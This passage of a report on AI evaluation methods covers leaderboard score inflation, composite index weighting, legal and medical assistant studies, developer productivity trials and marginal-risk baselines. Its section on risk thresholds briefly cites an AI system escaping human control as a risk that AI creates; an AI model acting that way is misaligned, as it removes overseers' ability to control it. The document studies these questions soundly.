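Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several scores will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. This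 data can help companies train models to please the leaderboard's voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena's operators replied in *Our response* that any developer could test several versions and that the effect was small. They pointed out that the identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error. They also objected to a simulated gain of about 100 points, which depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. (Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.) The operators estimate that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

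An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. No user would notice that difference, but it could move a model up several places where scores are close together. The operators are right that chance could explain the difference between 1,052 and 1,069, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores benefits from chance.

Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions of a model privately, but a released model's score stays "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release. These new votes remove the part of the gain from testing several versions that comes from luck. The rule doesn't address a different objection from the programmer Simon Willison, who argues that if developers can withdraw low scores unseen, they have a reason to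 tune models for the leaderboard, and the public can't see how many attempts a high score took.

The ranked model may not be the one the public gets, as happened with Llama 4. Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a model is ranked through an early release, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will receive.

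### How rankings differ between groups of voters

Arena's voters are self-selected. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that instead recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and had them compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then picked a winner overall and on each of four qualities. The researchers work for Prolific, the company through which they recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

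The study used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and gives each group its own adjustment, then weighted the results to match census data. An AI model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall but 13th on HELM, a collection of automatically scored tests.

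Some of this movement is probably chance. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, and many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. A company whose customers are mostly over 55 has good reason to look at that group's ranking before the overall one.

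These votes are also weak evidence about safety. People declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Most had asked for information or advice, and a model may never do anything unsafe in such conversations. Petrova and colleagues conclude that comparing models on safety requires conversations designed for that purpose.

### Indices that combine many tests

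A composite index combines the results of several tests into one number, usually as a weighted average. Different weights can reverse a ranking, as with the common and rare contracts earlier, so whoever designs the index partly decides which model ranks first.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed twice around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At first Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. In version 4.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis released on 4 September, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol and second to Claude Fable 5.1. By 9 September, in version 4.3, it was 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The top of that ranking, as Artificial Analysis published it, was:

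| Model | Score, version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 |

The choice of tests explains much of Astra's rise. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, an adaptation of OpenAI's GDPval. That test's weight fell from 20% in June to 10%. Astra did better than Sol on two tests added in version 4.2. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra beat Sol by 19 points. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead.

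The tie with Fable 5.1 depends just as much on the weights. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 scored higher on SciCode, another coding test. Each test counts for 10%.

Artificial Analysis had reasons for the changes unrelated to Astra. The best models were already scoring close to the maximum on one of the old tests, and adding tests with private questions makes it harder for developers to train for the index. Artificial Analysis had also held back updates for months to keep scores stable during other launches. The next table compares the June weights, as Artificial Analysis listed them, with those in version 4.3 and in version 5.0.1, which followed in the autumn.

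| Test | June, version 4.1 | September, version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 10% | Not included |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Not included | 15% | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| FrontierCode | Not included | Not included | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10%, as the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond |
| All other tests | 52% | 55% | 50% |

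A score from one version therefore can't be compared with a score from another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, updated after OpenAI released a successor, lists Astra at 57 instead of 53, but this doesn't mean the model improved.

A test's influence on an index depends on both its published weight and how its scores are converted to a common scale. In version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis converts an AA-Briefcase rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point lead thus becomes 5 percentage points, which adds 0.75 points to the index at a weight of 15%. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of that lead without changing the weight.

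One unusual result can also decide a composite ranking. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which AI agents attempted four tasks in the game Minecraft and human judges compared the results. The team KAIROS won with an average score of 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the average entrant, but would have come fourth without the waterfall-building task, on which it scored 2.81. Its scores on the other three tasks were between −0.23 and 0.15.

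## Carrying a test result over to real use

A law firm that has picked the model with the best scores still doesn't know how many faulty memos will reach its clients. To work that out, it will probably join several results together. The model did well on a benchmark, so a product built on it should draft well, and lawyers will catch most of the errors that remain. Each step may have good evidence behind it, but Reynolds argues that the conclusion can still lack support. If Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for an inference C, then

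Warr(C<sub>1</sub>) and Warr(C<sub>2</sub>) ⇏ Warr(C<sub>2</sub> ∘ C<sub>1</sub>)

Good evidence for each of two steps does not guarantee good evidence for taking one after the other. Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle.

### How two sound results can fail to combine

In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly on a benchmark that supplies the relevant legal texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by an application that searches a legal database. Both figures could be accurate and the reviewed memos could still often contain serious errors. If the application fails to find a controlling case (one that a court would have to follow) on 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Neither test measured this failure, because the benchmark involved no searching and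 the lawyers checked only the citations in the memos.

Writing out the claim record for each study exposes the problem.

| Field | Benchmark | Review study | What the firm wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model alone | An application with a database, plus reviewing lawyers | The same application and lawyers |
| Task population | Questions with the legal texts supplied | Routine research requests | The firm's own requests |
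| Conditions | No search needed | Lawyers check the citations in the draft | The firm's normal review |
| Measure | Correct answers | Invented citations caught | Any serious defect in the final memo |
| Period | When the benchmark was run | When the review took place | The next six months |

If two neighbouring entries differ, the firm needs evidence that the difference is harmless. In this case, it could ask lawyers to list the controlling cases for each request before they see the draft, then count how many are missing from the final memo.

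Two results can also fail to combine when every field matches. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D the state of its draft (defective or sound), and Z the event that the memo is defective after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

For each possible state of the draft, the firm takes the probability that a system with that benchmark result produces such a draft. It multiplies this by the probability that the final memo is defective, given both the draft and the benchmark result. It then adds up the products for all the possible states.

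A study of benchmarks and drafts can supply P(D | B). The formula also needs P(Z | D, B), but a study of reviewers usually supplies P(Z | D), an average over all the systems. Using this average instead assumes that, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark result doesn't help predict whether review will work. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and people who combine such studies seldom mention that they rely on it. The assumption fails if stronger systems make errors that are harder to spot.

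Suppose a strong and a weak system each draft 1,000 memos. The strong system's defects are mostly omitted cases, while the weak system's are mostly invented citations. Reviewers catch 90% of the defects overall and never introduce new ones.

| | Strong system | Weak system | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Defects caught in review | 63 | 297 | 360 (90%) |
| Final defect rate predicted from the 90% average | 1% | 3% | 2% |
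| Actual final defect rate | 3.7% | 0.3% | 2% |

The prediction is right for the two systems together but wrong about their order. The strong system's final memos are defective about twelve times as often as the weak system's. Comparing the claim records would not reveal this, because both studies cover the same systems, requests and kind of defect. Someone has to suspect that the errors differ, and the studies have to report each type of defect separately so that others can check.

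Specialists in educational testing could object that they have long known this, since Michael Kane's work on validity already requires evidence for every inference and assumption between a test score and its use. Reynolds concedes that the principle fills no gap in Kane's theory, but replies that Kane's warning about weak links in a chain of reasoning assumes that the links connect. With AI, different organisations often produce the evidence separately and someone else assembles it later, so evaluators should first check that it connects. The objection seems right about the theory, but there is still a practical case for Reynolds's procedure of comparing studies field by field. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who follow the procedure make better decisions, and Reynolds calls for such a test.

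### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

The legal research vendors who relied on the quality of their databases skipped such a step. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, checked such promises by putting 202 legal questions to three tools in spring 2024. They publicly registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad.

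An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to reply or gave no citation for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
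| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally prone to hallucination only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Retrieving documents did help, since GPT-4, which answered without retrieving any, hallucinated more often.

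The vendors and the researchers also used different measures. For example, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis could call that citation free of hallucination because the link leads to a real document. But a lawyer needs the cited document to support the point, and has to read it to find out whether it does.

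Reynolds likens the incomplete answers to the missing controlling case in the hypothetical. The comparison is loose, because a lawyer will notice a refusal or an answer without citations. Real citations that don't support the point are closer to the missing case, because a reviewer who checks only that the cited case exists can miss the problem.

These rates do not measure how often the tools fail in daily practice, because Magesh and colleagues wrote many of their questions to probe known difficulties, such as rules that differ between courts or have recently changed. Some questions had a false premise, but the tools were most accurate on those. The rates are also out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

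### Ten medical scenarios, with and without people

Lawyers at least have the training to check an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when members of the public use an LLM for a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

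Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants imagined being the patient in a medical scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

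| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| The participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

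The control group was significantly better at naming conditions than the people who used a model, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users succeeded, then about 47% of the controls did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The exchange failed in two places. First, participants often did not give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The participant went on to mention more symptoms in only seven of those 16.

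Second, participants did little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

The models made mistakes as well. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

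Part of the fall from about 95% to under 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer succeeded if it named one correct condition, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. This would have favored the models if they listed more conditions than people did. But it can't explain why the control group beat the people who used a model, because both groups were scored the same way.

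Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 relevant questions in the style of medical licensing exams, but in several cases they scored above 80% on a scenario's topic while fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios from the ones people found hard.

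### What newer medical studies add

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so by late 2026 the models they tested are about two years old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

Newer models don't always give better advice on whether to seek care. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement from older models to newer ones. The most accurate model, o1-mini, scored 74%. The form of the question also affects results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a test of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in which replacing exam-style questions with messages written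 like a patient's changed the overall result by 6.4 points. Neither study involved real users.

Other researchers have studied the first breakdown, in which the model does not learn enough about the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a tidy written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions, but most tests of models leave out this important step. In a classic study of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

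*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to ask users for details before it answers. In a study of 130 people, users preferred it to the model it was built on and rated it more helpful and relevant. Those ratings don't show whether the users made better decisions.

A clinic in Boston let a Google chatbot take the medical histories of 98 real patients before their appointments. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six of them, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases.

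None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study, which Google's parent company paid for, also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot did better than a nurse or a questionnaire.

None of these studies uses a current model to repeat Bean and colleagues' comparison, so the original figures are a poor guide to what people get from chatbots now. But better exam scores don't show that the problem has gone away.

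### Experienced developers on their own projects

The medical scenarios were still artificial, because the participants were not ill. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran on real work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, public software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs. Each task took about two hours, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools for it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

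Models were already doing well on software benchmarks, and nearly everyone expected the tools to save time.

| Source | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

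The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. Screen recordings show they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. Much of what the developers knew was not written down where a model could read it. The standards for finished work also differ from a benchmark's. In early tests on some of the same projects, AI agents often got the main function right but left out required documentation, formatting or tests.

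A trial a year earlier used a different kind of task and found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and found that those with AI tools finished about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible because the earlier trial used a task chosen by the researchers, while the later one studied experts working on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

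METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The time per task fell by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that earlier trials rarely faced. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

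If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on each of 60 tasks and by 50% on each of another 40, and all 100 would take equally long without it. AI saves 23% of the time across all 100 tasks, but if developers submit only the first 60, the trial will find a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks the real savings were probably larger than it measured.

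The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, also found that the benefit varied by task, with an estimated saving of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially.

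Asking people how much AI helps them avoids these problems, but people can misjudge this, as the first trial showed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median reported speed-up was threefold. METR doubts the gains are so large, partly because its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of the change in the value of their work. The tools had very likely improved since early 2025, but neither the survey nor the second trial can show by how much.

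### Extending a benchmark result or measuring directly

A practitioner with a good benchmark score can argue that it carries over to the intended use, or can measure performance there. Arguing takes little work and is often good enough for drawing up a shortlist of systems to try. Relying on it beyond the shortlist is reasonable if the score has predicted the outcome on similar work for several systems, or if errors do little harm and are easy to see. Measuring is safer when the outcome depends on how people use the model, because neither licensing exams nor simulated patients predicted how Bean and colleagues' participants would do.

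Direct measurement can be fairly simple. Reynolds's hypothetical employment-law firm takes 200 past requests on termination clauses and 200 on notice periods, and counts the defective memos before and after review. Review cuts the number from 38 to 1 for termination clauses and from 52 to 18 for notice periods. These are reductions of 97% and 65%, so no single catch rate would have been right for both.

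The firm tolerates defects in at most 3% of memos, and requires a one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate below that limit. One defect in 200 memos gives a bound of 2.35%, which is low enough. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two termination-clause memos in 200 are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so the firm needs more data before it can make the claim for those conditions. With no defects, it would need at least 99 memos to get the bound below 3%.

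The firm can use this study in place of the benchmark result, but the study doesn't confirm that result. All 400 requests went to the same application, which has only one benchmark score, so the firm can't tell whether a higher score would have meant fewer defects. To find out, it would have to run several systems on the same requests. But it doesn't need to know this to decide whether to use the application it has.

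Sampling memos can establish a defect rate, but not whether the assistant makes the lawyers better or faster. That requires comparing them with lawyers who work without it, most reliably in a randomised trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials. These include keeping the model version fixed, checking that the control group isn't secretly using AI, and planning in advance how to compare people with different amounts of AI experience. METR checked for forbidden AI use and found three cases in 54 recordings.

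The guidelines also include a template for reporting results, with nearly the same fields as a claim record. For METR's first trial, the completed template would read roughly as follows: for 16 experienced developers working on their own large projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI tools increased the time per task by an estimated 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%), compared with working without generative AI, and any wider claim needs further evidence. The word "permission" matters because the developers did not use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they could have.

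One of the guidelines sets a stricter threshold than usual for new claims about the effects of AI: a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This means that if AI made no difference, a result at least as extreme would occur in fewer than one in 200 trials. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown it found would count only as suggestive under this guideline.

A strict threshold reduces false alarms in a field where a single trial can influence policy. But METR would have needed about 60% more data to meet it with the same estimated effect, and the tools might have changed before it had collected that much. A firm making a decision it can reverse next month may reasonably accept weaker evidence. Nobody has yet checked whether trials that follow the guidelines give better results.

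Cost doesn't have to rule out a trial. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, though writing the scenarios also took seven doctors' time. In its first trial, METR paid developers $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000 in total.

A firm that can't afford either can check a few dozen closed files, run the assistant alongside normal work for a while without using its drafts, and keep a log of errors. Reynolds accepts such evidence for a narrower claim if the firm records what it has not tested. When the vendor replaces the model, the firm can reuse its sample of requests, lists of controlling cases and marking rules, but it has to collect and mark new drafts.

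## Choosing the baseline for a safety claim

When the vendor replaces its model, the law firm wants to know whether drafts will get worse. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. The firm's insurer may care more about how many clients faulty contracts will harm in total, which is a question about absolute risk, the total probability or amount of harm. A system can have a low marginal risk and a high absolute risk if the baseline is already dangerous.

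Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, write the definition as a subtraction:

MR = R<sub>new</sub> − R<sub>baseline</sub>

The result is positive if the new system adds risk and negative if it reduces risk. The formula does not specify what to subtract.

### One model, several baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists four baselines for advanced models: human performance on the same tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Tests for dangerous abilities often use another baseline, what people can find by searching the web.

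Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from an attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these for a baseline of attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how a model would change them.

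Suppose 100 criminal groups send forged invoices to small firms. With web search but no AI, each group runs 10 campaigns a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $500,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. A new model would raise the figures to 120 groups, 15 campaigns and a 3% success rate, increasing the expected damage to $27 million a year. The table adds hypothetical estimates for other tools.

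| Best tool the criminals have | Expected damage per year | What the new model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor web search | $6 million | $21 million |
| Web search | $10 million | $17 million |
| The developer's previous model | $22 million | $5 million |
| The best competing model | $26 million | $1 million |
| The new model | $27 million | |

The absolute risk is $27 million in every case. The developer could truthfully say that its model adds $1 million or that it adds $17 million, and a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell how both statements can be true.

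Human performance is the natural baseline when an AI system takes over work from people, as when driverless cars replace human drivers. In Chen and colleagues' case study, an organisation has two people score each application from 1 to 5, and calls in a third if their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. It wants to replace one of the two with a language model. Nobody knows which past scores were correct, so the researchers treat the existing process as tolerable and look for differences from it. This is practical, but Chen and colleagues admit that people often accept such processes only because no major failure has come to light. If the human reviewers have always favoured well-known applicants, a model that does the same will show no added risk when compared with them.

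For misuse, the performance of human experts serves as a different kind of baseline. A developer may decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can advise an attacker as well as an expert could. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting the threshold lower, for example halfway to expert level, especially for open-weight models. Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

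### The case for marginal risk

Much of the current interest in marginal risk comes from a debate about open-weight models. Critics of open release pointed to harmful things the models could help people do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that this evidence is incomplete without a comparison. For example, withholding a model may protect nobody if the dangerous information it provides is already on the first page of a web search.

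They proposed six steps for showing that a release adds risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a record of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises them. The table applies the steps to the forged invoices, assuming the new model is open-weight.

| Step | Entry for the forged invoices |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminal groups deceive small firms into paying forged invoices |
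| Estimate the existing risk without open models | $10 million a year, using web search |
| List the existing defences | Spam filters; banks' checks on unusual payments |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | A trial in which invoices written with the model deceive more people than those written with web search |
| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Banks could delay first payments to new accounts, which would stop most of the extra fraud |
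| State the uncertainty and assumptions | The groups can run the model themselves; the added damage could be anywhere from $5 million to $40 million |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not show an increase in risk by themselves, not that they were wrong. The steps also helped them distinguish cases that the debate had treated alike. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use AI too. They considered the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where they saw no easy defence.

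A developer can't decide whether to release a model from this procedure alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it doesn't include weighing the benefits of release against the added risk, or accounting for what society loses if the developer withholds the model.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Chen and colleagues give several reasons why evaluators often can't establish the absolute risk of a process. A court can't know what a defendant in custody would have done if released on bail. A buyer may discover a supplier's fraud only years later. The absolute risk of catastrophes is even harder to establish because, as Williams and colleagues note, they are rare and there is little data about them. A trial can still show that a model doubles people's success rate at some step of an attack, even if nobody knows how many attacks to expect.

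A ratio alone is a poor measure of harm. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, advise stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If one cause kills a million people a year and another kills ten, a 5% rise means 50,000 extra deaths a year from the first and one every two years from the second. Following this advice requires an estimate of the baseline as well as the ratio, which brings back much of the difficulty of measuring absolute risk. Even so, a rough range such as "between 10 and 1,000 extra frauds a year" is more useful than "twice as many".

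Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as an AI system escaping human control. A risk of the second kind has zero probability in a world without AI, so its marginal risk against that baseline equals its absolute risk. The marginal risk can look small or disappear when the baseline is competing models instead. For example, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) leaves out loss of control because there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That limit is reasonable for guidance about open release, but a reader could mistake the omission for a finding that the risk is small.

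### Baselines before and after AI

Alaga and Chen draw the most important distinction between baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invoice example, web search is a pre-AI baseline and the best competing model is a post-AI one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which kind they use.

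A single document can use both a fixed baseline and a changing one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets levels of dangerous capability, defined against fixed dates, and the safeguards that each level requires. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, however, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, so its decision depends partly on what competitors have done since those dates.

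A post-AI baseline can rise with each release, for example if a developer or an industry accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the one before it.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

After ten releases that each add 5%, the risk is 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or 1.63, times what it was, although each release passed the same test. A single release that added 63% would have failed, but the developer could have passed by spreading the increase over ten releases. If the limit were a 20% increase over the starting point, the fourth release would have exceeded it. Alaga and Chen warn that each model can seem incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

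The pre-AI baseline also has weaknesses. Refusing to release one model won't restore the conditions of 2021 if criminals can already download another. Defences have changed too, so the same attack might now be easier both to attempt and to stop. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a post-AI comparison, which shows what the release would change today, while a government that wants to know how dangerous AI has made the world needs the pre-AI baseline. Once a developer has done the underlying estimates, publishing both comparisons takes little extra work. In the invoice example, the statement would be "$1 million more than the best competing model, and $17 million more than web search".

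Railways have a stricter rule than either. The European principle GAMAB (the French initials for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, as Williams and colleagues explain. No increase is permitted, so if each new system really is as safe as the last, risk stays level or falls over a chain of ten approvals instead of rising by 63%.

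The word "globally" allows for trade-offs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a related principle, under which an adverse risk may be acceptable if the system reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. For example, a new signalling system might cause a few more minor faults but prevent collisions. Applying this principle to AI would require a way to weigh, say, more fraud against fewer medical errors, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack a method for adding up different risks.

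Risk can rise even under a rule that allows no increase if the tests are imprecise. An evaluator who can't detect increases smaller than 5% might approve ten of them in a row and report "no worse than before" each time. A limit on the risk per journey also doesn't limit total harm. If the accident rate stays the same and the number of journeys doubles, accidents double, which matters for AI systems whose use is growing fast.

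### The control group in an uplift study

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, usually a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. One group uses the model, a control group doesn't, and the uplift is the difference in their results. The control group is the baseline, so the measured uplift depends partly on what its members are allowed to use.

The next table gives hypothetical success rates for novices and experts, with 100 people in each group.

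| Tools allowed | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| Web search | 20% | 70% |
| Web search and an earlier model | 32% | 73% |
| Web search and the new model | 35% | 74% |

For novices, the new model's uplift is 30 points over no tools, 15 points over web search and 3 points over the earlier model. For experts, the uplift over the same baselines is 14, 4 and 1 points. Both "the model gives substantial help" and "the model gives almost no help" describe these results.

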